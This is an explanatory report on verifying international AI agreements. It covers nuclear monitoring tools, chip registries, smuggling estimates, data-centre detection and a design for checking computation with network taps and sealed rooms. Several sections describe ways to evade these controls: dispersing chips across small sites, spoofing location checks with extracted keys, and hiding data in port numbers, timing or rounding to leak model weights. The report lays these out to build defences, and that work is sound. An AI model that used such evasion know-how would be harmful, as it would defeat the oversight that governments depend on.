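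The preparation would include a way to inspect chips without exposing the data on them. Nuclear inspections offer no model for this, because inspectors never had to work out what a computer had been used for, and AI chips leave nothing like the uranium particles that revealed nuclear activity in Iran.

Baker counts civilian use as a similarity between nuclear technology and AI, since the material and equipment behind nuclear power can also serve a weapons programme. But ordinary businesses use AI chips on a far larger scale than they use enriched uranium. Baker's cost estimates assume that inspectors can focus on data centres and that mass-market chips can't be used to evade the rules.

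Copying weakens the comparison with AI further. Nuclear accounting works because removing plutonium from a store leaves less of it there. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so the accounts still balance, and portal monitors designed to detect missiles would not stop a person carrying a storage drive. An inventory can therefore help a verifier track chips, but not the models trained on them.

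## How does machine learning already help monitor nuclear agreements?

The cameras, sensors and satellites that monitor nuclear agreements produce more data than people can easily review. In 2021, the IAEA maintained more than 1,300 surveillance cameras at nuclear facilities. At some facilities, a single month of video takes several working days to review, according to *Deep Learning Techniques To Increase Productivity Of Safeguards Surveillance Review*. Machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples instead of following programmer-written rules, now does some of the sorting. Its use is most developed for camera footage and seismic signals, and less so for satellite images. Nobody has yet adopted a proposal to use satellites and AI in place of nuclear inspectors.

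### Camera footage

Inspectors reviewing camera footage often look for casks, the heavy containers that carry used reactor fuel from cooling ponds to dry storage. Used fuel contains plutonium, so inspectors want to know about every movement. The usual software flags any motion in the picture, relevant or not. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) describes the IAEA's work on a replacement. The team trained neural networks to recognise casks at power plants with CANDU reactors, a Canadian design. Footage from these plants is particularly laborious to review. Cameras send images to a server, the network marks the periods when a cask moves, and the review software shows these to an inspector with a partly completed report. In tests, the network was far more accurate than motion detection.

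The network detects cask movements rather than theft, and an inspector then checks whether the operator declared those movements. This makes the network much easier to train, because ordinary cask movements are more common than diversions.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is introducing a similar tool at installations across the EU. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026) reports that the tool can cut the events needing manual review over six months from 700 to 11, while still finding everything that matters. The centre, the European Commission's science service, developed the tool itself. Its announcement gives no miss rate, though a verifier needs to know whether any of the other 689 events were important.

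*Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that sorts surveillance pictures into relevant and irrelevant. A large vision model, already trained on other images, extracts the main features of each picture, and a much smaller model then does the sorting. An inspector labels the pictures that the software selects as most useful for training, and the software applies those labels to similar pictures. The paper, which has co-authors from the IAEA and the European Commission's energy department, includes results from a validation campaign at the inspectorates.

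Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues (2026) are still testing another approach, described in *FatCat*. They use models trained on both images and text, so that a reviewer can search footage by typing a description. They tried their tools at a training exercise, processing the images overnight and showing the results on the last day. The audience liked the text searches, but that is little evidence of how many relevant images the tools would miss.

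### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, but its organisation, the CTBTO, already collects data from seismic stations and from sensors that pick up sound in the ocean and very low-pitched sound in the air. Most of what analysts study turns out to be earthquakes. Before they can study an event, someone has to work out which signals, recorded at stations thousands of kilometres apart, came from the same source. A program called NET-VISA helps with this, as follows:

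1. Stations send their recordings to the CTBTO's data centre in Vienna.
2. Detection software marks each point where a signal rises sharply above its recent average, and measures its arrival time, strength and direction.
3. NET-VISA proposes events that could explain these detections, each with a place, depth, time and magnitude.
4. It scores each event by comparing how probable the detections would be if the event had happened with how probable they would be otherwise. It adjusts the events to improve their scores and drops the weak ones.
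5. About six hours after the signals arrive, the list is ready. Analysts first review a list from an older program, Global Association, and then press a button to see what NET-VISA would add.
6. The analysts correct, accept or reject each event, and the CTBTO sends the reviewed bulletin to governments.

Under the treaty, governments judge whether an event was a nuclear test. NET-VISA doesn't distinguish explosions from earthquakes. Seismologists do that separately, for example by comparing different kinds of wave, since an explosion pushes outwards in all directions while an earthquake comes from rock slipping along a fault.

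A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the scoring works. Suppose a proposed event would produce a signal at a given station 80% of the time, and noise would produce a matching signal 1% of the time. Each station with a matching signal then multiplies the odds that the event is real by 80. A silent station that had a 90% chance of detecting the event divides those odds by about ten. If the odds start at a million to one against an event at that place and time, three matching stations and one silent one bring them to about 20 to 1 against, and the program drops the event. With a fourth matching station, the odds become about 4 to 1 in favor, and the program keeps it.

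The starting odds come partly from a map of past earthquakes, so a secret test in a usually quiet place would start with lower odds. In the example, if the starting odds were a hundred times lower, a fifth station would have to match. The program allows some chance of an event anywhere, and its developers point to North Korea's 2013 test, which had an overall score of 821.5 despite a location score of −12.7. A much smaller explosion, detected by fewer stations, would have less margin to offset a low location score.

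From July 2018 to July 2019, the CTBTO compared the two programs' lists with the bulletin that its analysts had reviewed:

| | NET-VISA | Global Association |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulletin events missing from the program's list | about 14% | about 30% |
| Events on the program's list that were not in the bulletin | about 53% | about 56% |

NET-VISA therefore missed less than half as many events as the older program and raised slightly fewer false ones. Some events that didn't reach the bulletin were real but too small to qualify. The comparison isn't fully independent, because NET-VISA learns from earlier bulletins and analysts had taken some events in this one from NET-VISA's list. But in a separate test on 2013 data, NET-VISA found more independently confirmed events than the older program or the analysts.

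More than half the events on either list did not reach the bulletin. That is tolerable because analysts check the lists, and rejecting a false event takes them little time, whereas a missed event might be a nuclear test. The error rate would be far too high if the lists were used to make accusations. When the CTBTO chose how much past data NET-VISA should learn from, it weighted a missed event ten times as heavily as a false one.

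All CTBTO analysts have used NET-VISA since January 2018, but only to supplement the older program. One reason for caution, according to *Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (2023), is that the automatic lists would be the organisation's first sign of a suspicious explosion. The older program had detected every North Korean test. The CTBTO was still modifying NET-VISA in September 2025 (Shashkin, *Software Engineering Aspects of Modifying and Enhancing NET-VISA*, 2025).

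### Too few violations to learn from

Known violations are rare, which leaves few real examples for training detectors. North Korea tested six nuclear devices between 2006 and 2017. Baker found no significant diversion from a facility under IAEA safeguards, so inspectors are unlikely to have much footage of one.

Developers can make up some of the shortage with artificial examples. Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial intelligence and its convergence with nuclear safety security and safeguards* describes Limbo, a collection of images released in 2023 by Sandia National Laboratories in the United States. It shows containers of uranium hexafluoride, the compound that enrichment plants process. Few real images were public, so Sandia added computer-generated ones and trained models on them to find and classify the containers. The IAEA's *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025),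 which summarises a workshop with outside experts, encourages such experiments but recommends checking how well the artificial data works in real situations.

The shortage affects testing as well as training. Suppose inspectors stage 20 diversions and a model catches them all. A model that misses 14% of diversions would still do that about one time in twenty. Inspectors would need to stage roughly 300 diversions, with no misses, to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 1%. Even then, the test would cover only the methods the inspectors had thought of.

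A model that works at one site may also fail at another. Casado-Coscolla and colleagues train a separate model for each camera and area of interest because the relevant objects and activities vary so much between facilities. However, this means someone has to train and check every new model.

The results of seismic software can also vary by region. For one 15-month period, NET-VISA listed 1.16 times as many events as the older program worldwide, but 2.16 times as many in the eastern Mediterranean. The developers' best explanation was that NET-VISA used certain stations much more. For example, it linked one station on Crete to local events 5,050 times, compared with 331 for the older program. Analysts confirmed at least some of the extra events, but the developers had not established exactly why there were so many.

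Deliberate deception is harder to test for because a government, unlike an earthquake, can adapt to the detector. It could hide a forbidden movement inside a routine one, invent a harmless explanation for it, or plant false evidence. The IAEA workshop warned that generative AI allows disinformation on an unprecedented scale, including fake images, video and documents. This matters because the agency already uses AI to find and prioritise public information about nuclear activities.

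### Satellites instead of inspectors

Human analysts made one of the best-known recent discoveries in satellite images. *Eyes in the Sky* (Korda, 2026) recounts how independent researchers found 320 new missile silos in China in 2021. Silos are fairly easy to spot because building one means digging a deep hole, usually far from any city. Digging a silo for an American Minuteman missile produced about 1,100 cubic metres of earth.

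In *Inspections without Inspectors*, a report for the Federation of American Scientists, Morić and Korda (2025) propose giving satellites a much larger role. They wrote it three months before New START expired, when Russia was refusing inspections. Under their plan, the United States and Russia would keep the treaty's limits and resume exchanging data, but check each other's compliance by satellite. Morić and Korda call the approach "cooperative technical means" because each side would help the other make its satellite observations.

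The inspecting side could choose a silo and a time, and the host would open the door as a satellite passed. To let the inspecting side count warheads, the host would take the cover off the missile's front section and expose the re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back through the atmosphere. Satellites disturb a base less than visiting inspectors do, so they could make more checks, which would help if the checks were random. If a state had secretly overloaded one missile in ten, 18 accurate checks, the yearly number of inspections under New START, would find at least one overloaded missile about 85% of the time. Fifty checks would do so more than 99% of the time.

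AI plays a fairly modest part in the plan. Radar satellites, which can see at night and through cloud, would watch air bases while software detected, classified and counted nuclear bombers. Sharper optical satellites would then read codes painted on the aircraft. At warhead stores, the host country might lay metal chains across the access roads. A passing truck would move the chains, and software could detect this by comparing radar images from before and after, then alert an analyst. Morić and Korda illustrate the aircraft counting with radar images of a Russian air base from 2020.

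According to Morić and Korda, the IAEA compares series of radar images to detect undeclared activity at nuclear facilities. But the IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026) lists satellite radar data processing and machine-learning analysis tools among the 17 capabilities for which the agency most needs outside support. The agency's 2025 workshop recommended that it develop its own benchmarks for satellite image analysis, to find out how well models perform under the conditions inspectors face.

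Whether the images are sharp enough depends on the task. One commercial image of a submarine shows five bumps inside its open missile tubes, which might be missile canisters or seals to keep water out. Commercial satellites typically show details as small as about 30 centimetres. American spy satellites can show details of 10 centimetres or smaller, as outsiders worked out after President Trump posted a classified image in 2019. Morić and Korda think that resolution would probably be enough to tell whether a silo was loaded, given good weather and some cooperation, but they acknowledge that a host could put an inflatable decoy in the silo.

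The limits on what a satellite can see are also part of the plan's appeal. A host would have more control over what it revealed than during a visit, and the inspecting side could not learn a warhead's exact dimensions or what it was made of. This is a form of structured transparency, in which distance hides details roughly as the soft cover did during New START inspections. Commercial images also let a government publish evidence of a violation without revealing how good its own satellites are.

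But distance also hides evidence of cheating. A satellite can't tell whether a re-entry vehicle contains a real warhead or a dummy, so the count would give only the maximum number of real warheads. Morić and Korda concede that cheating with a few weapons might go unnoticed and that, at least initially, detection would be less likely than with inspectors on site. But they argue that a build-up large enough to matter would still be visible. They cite an American assessment from January 2025, made after years without inspections, which found with high confidence that Russia had not engaged in any large-scale activity above the treaty's limits.

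Before New START took effect, General Kevin Chilton, then head of the U.S. command responsible for nuclear forces, warned that without the treaty the United States would lose its right to inspect Russian forces. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, which quotes him, accepts that satellites and other national means provide a great deal of information, but argues that inspections and data exchanges add to it. AI raises a newer concern, not yet established, that biased training data might distort the reading of images of strategic weapons. Sara Al-Sayed of the Union of Concerned Scientists is researching this question, according to her staff profile.

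Iran shows what can happen when inspectors lose access. In early 2026, the IAEA could not verify the size, composition or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium, according to CFJC Today's *UN nuclear watchdog says it’s unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. ExchangeMonitor's *IAEA Director General* (2026) reports that this was still the case in June, a year after American and Israeli strikes on Iranian nuclear sites. Satellite images can show buildings and roads, but software cannot determine how much uranium is in a container that inspectors cannot reach. The cooperative plan has a similar weakness, because if a host stopped opening its silos, the other side would have only ordinary satellite surveillance.

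### Who draws the conclusion

In current systems, people decide what the evidence means. The IAEA workshop concluded that AI could not replace the agency's analysts and inspectors or recommend conclusions about whether a state was keeping its commitments. It noted that people can't always explain how a model reached its output, and that language models sometimes give plausible but completely wrong answers. It suggested smaller, more transparent models for some tasks.

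An explanation matters because the IAEA reports to a board of 35 member states, which decides whether a country has broken its safeguards agreement. The accused government will dispute the evidence, and its allies may sit on the board. An inspector can show the board a picture of a cask and the declaration that omits it. A high score from a model would be much less persuasive, particularly if the model's training data had to remain secret.

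Some people already suspect the agency of deferring to AI. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, denied that it blindly accepted the conclusions of "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal's summary of his remarks. He said that AI helped to filter and order information, but that inspectors drew the conclusions.

Experience with nuclear monitoring therefore supports using machine learning to sort evidence, and the best published figures come from NET-VISA. That experience provides no comparable evidence that a machine can judge compliance, because the IAEA, Euratom and the CTBTO do not use software for that purpose.

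## How could undeclared chips and data centres be found?

Inspectors checking Iraq's declared nuclear sites missed the secret facilities it had built, and a government could hide AI chips in the same way. A verifier therefore has to look for undeclared chips.

Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten ways to detect violations and group them by whose cooperation they need:

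- Five need no permission from the suspected state: satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial records.
- Three need that state to let inspectors visit its data centres, chip factories and AI developers.
- Two need chip makers to change their products, so that chips report where they are or whether someone is using them in a forbidden way.

A determined state could get around any one of these, so Wasil and colleagues would combine several.

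Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals, some for whole agreements and some only for verification. They sort each proposal's measures by purpose: stopping monitored chips from being used to break the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, or finding existing chips outside it. All eight proposals have measures for the first two purposes, but two have none for finding hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect finding hidden chips to be the first of the three tasks to become impossible if violations begin to require fewer chips.

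### What shows from outside

A data centre needs a large power supply, and it needs a large cooling system because nearly all the electricity it uses becomes heat. xAI's Colossus data centre drew about 300 MW with 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kW per chip including cooling. The table uses that figure to estimate the power smaller sites would need, and includes Koopmanschap and Barten's description of the cooling each would need.

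| Chips | Power | Usual cooling equipment | Does it look unusual? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Yes, on such a small building |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Air-cooled chillers | No, hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have them |
| 100 | 0.15 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | No, 43% of American commercial buildings have them |

The 15 MW site stands out mainly because it has a cooling tower but needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have one. The 1.5 MW site looks like any mid-sized business.

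The limited test evidence fits this pattern. Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres found every one above 10 MW in its test but missed all four below that. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the smallest site satellites can reliably find has about 10,000 chips, but they acknowledge that this estimate depends on Clymer's analysis alone. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

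Infrared images can show the heat from a site even if its equipment is out of view, but they don't show what produced the heat. Electricity records have a similar weakness, because smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines draw roughly constant power day and night, just as data centres do. The United States alone has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. A steady load of 15 MW would therefore be easy to see in a utility's records but hard to identify as AI. A load of 1.5 MW would not stand out, because a great many sites draw that much.

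Still, the two kinds of evidence are useful together, since an ordinary-looking warehouse that draws 15 MW is worth investigating. Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), adds that governments may share electricity data more readily than other intelligence because it is less sensitive. But the verifier needs the utility's help to get the data, which won't cover a site that generates its own power.

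All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide. If a state is hiding chips, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although they think the upper end would be difficult. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider disguised or underground sites on land a more likely problem than underwater ones. For underwater sites, they find satellite images most useful during construction and maintenance. Baker and colleagues count satellite images only as a supplement to stronger methods.

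### Following the chips

The alternative to searching for secret data centres is to track the chips themselves, which Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect to be more reliable. One reason is that developers are learning to spread a training run across several sites, so a violator may not need a large building. Another is that very few companies can make the chips. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on three producers of high-bandwidth memory and on ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

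Chip accounting would start at the factory. Inspectors could estimate a factory's maximum output from its floor area or number of lithography machines, and compare that with the declared output. Each chip would get an identity number in a registry. Inspectors would then check random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, to see whether they were at their registered locations. If this worked for every new chip, inspectors would only have to search for chips sold before the registry began.

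Many AI chips are already unaccounted for. Koopmanschap and Barten use data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, which put the world's stock at 20.2 million leading AI chips. Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of these, but it had looked only for large sites and had identified the buildings housing just 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten guess that about a million chips would remain unaccounted for after further work. At 1.5 kW each, a million chips would draw 1.5 GW, far too much to hide in one place, but they could be split among a hundred sites of 10,000 chips each.

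That guess is less certain than it looks, because nobody outside the industry counts chips directly. Epoch AI infers the number of Nvidia chips from the company's revenue and prices, since Nvidia doesn't consistently break down its sales by chip. In April 2026, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated its total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, a unit based on the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. It had counted Oracle's chips twice, once under Oracle and once under "Other". The error was about as large as the quantity that Koopmanschap and Barten think might be missing, so estimates this rough can't support an accusation against a government.

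The later a registry starts, the more computing power goes untracked. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months. If total computing power grows at the same rate, a nine-month delay would double the untracked amount. Once the registry was running, the untracked older chips would fall to half of total computing power after nine months and to about 6% after three years, but a violator could still use them.

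### How many chips go missing today

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the scale of smuggling gives some idea of how well sellers and governments now track these chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate would be about a third of China's AI computing power.

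Epoch AI made this estimate in two ways. It first added up chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or were diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that came from one case, in which American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. Another large share came from Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, of which Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Courts have not yet ruled on most of the allegations, and some of the missing chips may never have reached China.

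Epoch AI then had to guess what share of smuggling becomes known. It used a central estimate of 25%, based partly on an analogy with tax evasion, and a range of 10% to 80%. The same known cases imply eight times as much smuggling if the share is 10% as they do if it is 80%.

For the second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers on the Chinese black market by the likely sales of each. It took this method from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank that had found 132 online listings in China for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called the data patchy and likely unreliable. The two estimates had medians of about 530,000 and 700,000. Their rough agreement is reassuring, but both depend heavily on assumptions about what investigators never saw.

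Customs records provide a separate check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. A government planning a secret cluster could falsify its own customs records, but it would have more trouble falsifying its trading partners' records.

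Smuggled chips are not necessarily in secret data centres. Selling them is legal in China, so their owners have little reason to hide them from the Chinese government. That government might be able to declare many of them if it joined an agreement and wanted to do so. The smuggling estimates show how many chips sellers can lose track of when the buyer's government isn't helping to find them.

### Location checks

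A chip's reply times could also help to show where it is. In the version Scher and Thiergart describe, servers around the world send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, the message and reply together covered at most 1,200 kilometres. The chip must be within 600 kilometres of Singapore, which rules out mainland China. Delays in cables and equipment can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not nearer.

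The check works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Each chip would sign its replies with a secret key, but anyone who extracted the key could use another device to reply in its place. A chip that stops replying is suspicious, but its silence does not reveal where it went. Chips sold without the feature cannot reply.

American lawmakers are considering a bill on chip tracking, the Chip Security Act. ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March 2026, in a form that would let the Commerce Department accept other safeguards, such as inspections, instead of location tracking. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Congressman Bill Foster, as reported in Newsroom America's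 *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told him, though not in writing, that the company could track its chips. In November 2026, the bill was still being considered for inclusion in the annual defence bill.

Even if the bill passes, it will only help the United States track the chips it exports. A mutual agreement would also have to cover chips inside the United States and chips that China makes for itself.

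### People who know

People have to design, build, power and run a secret data centre. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 on Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 on Google's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others, such as construction and maintenance workers.

Large teams find it hard to keep secrets. If each of 287 people had a 1% chance of reporting a violation, independently of the others, there would be about a 94% chance that at least one would report it. With 20 people, the chance would be only 18%. A government would also choose people it trusted and keep watch on them, so the real chance for a small secret project could be much lower. As AI systems take over more of the research, projects may need fewer people who could report them.

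Baker and colleagues suggest letting employees see, in confidence, parts of what their employer has declared, so that they can notice what is missing. Employees would also meet the verifier regularly in person, which would make it harder for an employer to stop them from speaking. Interviews might catch people who don't intend to reveal anything, if their accounts conflict, but it is unclear how often this would work against well-prepared liars.

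Financial rewards can also encourage people to report violations. In May 2026, the US Senate passed a bill that would give people who report illegal chip exports 10% to 30% of the resulting fines, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. Wasil and colleagues cite a similar American programme for financial fraud, in which three people who exposed abuses at Merrill Lynch earned $83 million. But an engineer who exposed a secret government project would risk far more than they did, including prison, and might have to leave the country to collect the reward.

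Intelligence agencies can look for such people without the suspected state's consent, and can intercept communications. The Soviet biological weapons programme stayed largely hidden until an insider defected. Intercepting traffic from a data centre is less promising, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the internal network. Agencies' evidence is also hard to share, and countries with weak agencies would depend on stronger ones. Baker and colleagues argue that a third country could rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States, since each has reasons to do so.

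### Inspecting a suspected site

Someone usually has to go inside a suspected site to confirm or dismiss the suspicion. The international ban on chemical weapons lets a member request a challenge inspection at short notice when it suspects a violation. At a suspected data centre, inspectors would look for racks of AI chips. If they found some, they could compare the chips' identity numbers with the registry. Working out what the chips had been used for is a separate problem, which also arises at declared sites.

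In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) points out that the bill mentions only "periodic" audits, which could be predictable enough for an owner to move the chips beforehand.

Inspectors also need to know where to go, so challenge inspections are a good way to follow up a tip but a poor way to search a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. If inspectors could make 300 visits a year, they could visit them all in one to five years. But there are between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres above 1 MW, and a year of visits might cover as little as 1% of them. A disguised data centre wouldn't be on the inspectors' list at all.

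A state may refuse an inspection to hide a violation or to protect unrelated military secrets in the building. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could treat refusal itself as a violation, as nuclear inspectors in effect do. That would discourage refusals, but the other side would still not know what was in the building.

### The size an agreement can cover

Of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, one bans clusters that can perform more than 10^20 operations a second, and another bans those above 10^19. If each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, these limits equal 100,000 and 10,000 chips, and a verifier has a reasonable chance of spotting sites that large from outside. But the same two proposals require licences from 1,000 and 100 chips upwards, respectively. Scher and colleagues would monitor any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. A cluster of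 that size would draw about 24 kW, too little for any satellite to detect.

A government can promise to stay below a limit of 16 chips, but its rival would have to rely almost entirely on chip accounts and informants to check. If the accounts could be wrong by 50,000 chips, the rival would have to plan for a possible secret project of that size, whatever the treaty's limit was. Splitting the chips among fifty ordinary-looking buildings would make training slower and more awkward, but not necessarily impossible. An agreement therefore can't credibly rule out a secret project that needs no more chips than could stay hidden in total. The seriousness of that gap depends on what those chips could train, and how fast.

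Baker and colleagues doubt that any verification system could keep a given capability out of reach forever, because violations will tend to need fewer chips over time. They would use verification to monitor the most advanced projects, so that governments can learn what new systems can do and prepare defences before smaller or hidden groups can build the same thing.

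## How can a data centre show what its chips did without exposing its secrets?

A registry can show that a data centre holds 100,000 AI chips, but not what they are computing. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes a way to check what the chips computed without letting an inspector read the records. It is a working draft, published to attract corrections, and nobody has built the whole system, but it covers every step from the cable to the inspector's finding.

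Cankaya assumes the worst case, in which the prover is a government working with all its companies to break the rules unnoticed, and the verifier is a rival government that wants to steal the prover's secrets. The system has to capture enough to identify each use of a model. Cankaya thinks a verifier can't learn enough from totals, such as the compute used in training, to tell whether a country is keeping to rules on which models may run and what people may use them for.

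### From the cable to the finding

The system works as follows:

1. Guards, cameras and sensors watch a group of servers whose only connections to the outside are known cables. For a model that answers users' requests, the group might contain a few hundred chips. This step protects the verifier, because a hidden cable or radio would bypass all the others.
2. A network tap on each cable copies the passing data and turns each batch into a commitment. This also protects the verifier, because the prover can't invent a different record later.
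3. The tap sends only the commitments to the verifier. The prover gets a copy of everything the tap sends and recomputes the commitments from its own data, to make sure that no secrets are leaving with them.
4. The prover stores the data on its own premises, with a manifest that says which batches belong to which job. The verifier never holds the data, so it has nothing to copy or lose.
5. The verifier later picks commitments at random and asks for the data behind them. The prover can't tell in advance which records it will have to produce, so it can't tidy up only those.
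6. The prover loads the requested data into a sealed room, where computers with no outside connection compare it with the commitments. They then recompute the declared work and test whether the agreement allowed it.
7. The computers release a finding in an agreed format, which both sides see. If nothing is wrong, it might list only the commitments that passed. This protects the prover's secrets, while the verifier gets its answer.

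Because the prover keeps the data, the verifier can also recheck old records with better software, so a prover that fools the current tests may still be caught later.

Storing the data that the chips send out is affordable. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, which gives a more detailed design for the taps, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) estimate that 100,000 chips running at full speed would send out at most 1,260 petabytes a year, even in a very wasteful format. Hard drives for that much data would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre.

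However, a commitment can reveal a short message. Nobody can work backwards from a commitment to the data, but the verifier can compute the commitments for many likely messages and look for a match. Chatbots often send their answers one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a model's vocabulary might contain about 200,000 tokens. If each token had its own commitment, the verifier could make a table of the commitments for every possible token and use it to look up the whole answer. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could make about 5 × 10^20 guesses in a month, enough to recover ordinary text up to about seven tokens long. Data centres can prevent this by making each commitment cover a much longer stretch of data.

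### Trust without shared chips

The taps and the sealed room both process the prover's secrets on equipment that the verifier relies on, so both sides have to trust it. Scher and Thiergart call such computing infrastructure "a tall order". According to Cankaya, nuclear researchers tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. An attacker can sabotage a modern chip during manufacture in ways that are nearly impossible to detect afterwards.

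Under Cankaya's plan, each side therefore trusts only its own computers. The parts both sides must trust are simple optical ones, such as splitters. A splitter can be two glass fibres fused together so that light entering one leaves through both. It contains no electronics, and either side can examine it under a microscope. One splitter gives the prover its copy of whatever the tap sends.

The sealed room would hold three separate sets of computers, one each for the prover, the verifier and a third party. All three would receive the same data and run the same checks, and nothing would leave the room until their results matched. The prover's computers couldn't get a false record approved, because the verifier's results would differ. The verifier's computers would have access to the weights but couldn't send them out, because their output wouldn't match that of the other two.

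Recomputing the work of a large model takes fast chips, which are too complex for either side to vet fully. Cankaya would have a small, simple computer supervise each fast chip. The computer would give the chip the inputs to a declared job, then compare the chip's result with the declared one. The chip would not receive the declared result, so a compromised chip couldn't fake a match.

Leaking even a few bits from the sealed room could matter, because the verifier's programmable computers there work directly on the prover's secrets. But the room might need only three racks of equipment, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

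Zero-knowledge proofs, which Cankaya treats as a backup plan, might eventually remove the need for a verifier's computer near the data. Cankaya cites a system that takes about 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single run of a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 proofs a day, which is plenty for random sampling. But leading models are much larger, and current proofs usually reveal a model's architecture and don't exactly reproduce the way AI chips round numbers.

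### Hidden messages and hidden work

A prover might run a forbidden job and hide the results in permitted traffic. For example, a computer that opens an internet connection can often choose its own port number, and choosing between 5000 and 5001 sends one bit. At 1,000 connections a second, that is about 10 megabytes a day.

Cankaya and colleagues propose that the tap overwrite such fields with random numbers. A side that chose these numbers alone could hide messages in them, so each side commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the device combines the two. The tap also holds data briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, which removes most of the information a sender could hide in the timing.

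The model's answers could still carry hidden information. Small rounding differences between chips can change an answer slightly, and if a check tolerates such changes, a prover can use them to hide information. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that about 0.1 bits per token could be hidden this way. If 200,000 chips each produced 2,000 tokens a second, the prover could leak 40 million bits a second, enough to copy out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This worst case assumes that the prover controls every answer. Recomputation that reproduced the original answers exactly would remove most of the problem.

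Taps on the outside cables can also miss work that stays inside. A forbidden job might run for weeks and send out only a short result, or none until the agreement ends. The verifier therefore needs to know whether the declared work left enough spare capacity for such a job. Suppose 10,000 chips run for 30 days, which is 7.2 million chip-hours, and the verifier can account for 95% of them. The remaining 360,000 chip-hours could supply about 5 × 10^23 FLOP if each chip can perform 10^15 operations a second and runs at 40% of that rate. That would be too little to break a limit of 10^25 FLOP per training run, but enough to break a limit of 10^23.

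A verifier could check whether a server is secretly using its memory for something else by filling that memory with random data, then requesting random pieces and timing the replies. Retrieving data from the server's own memory takes roughly 100 nanoseconds, whereas fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds. A server that had put the memory to another use would therefore have to answer late or wrongly. But Cankaya knows of no demonstration that a probe on the network can distinguish one server's memory from another's.

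The design suits inference better than training, which is a serious limitation because many proposed agreements focus mainly on training. A model that answers questions exchanges fairly little data with the outside, whereas the chips in a training run constantly exchange enormous amounts with one another. To monitor training, the verifier would have to treat the whole cluster as one sealed group or tap the much faster internal links, probably recording only random samples. Cankaya would start with inference and rely on audits of finished models until checks on training are ready.

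### How many records does the verifier need to check?

If the verifier checks a random fraction p of all records, each false record has a 1 − p chance of being missed. The chance of missing all k false records is (1 − p)^k, so the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| False records | Chance of catching at least one if the verifier checks 0.1% | If it checks 1% |
| --- | --- | --- |
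| 5,000 | 99.3% | Almost 100% |
| 500 | 39% | 99.3% |
| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 1 | 0.1% | 1% |

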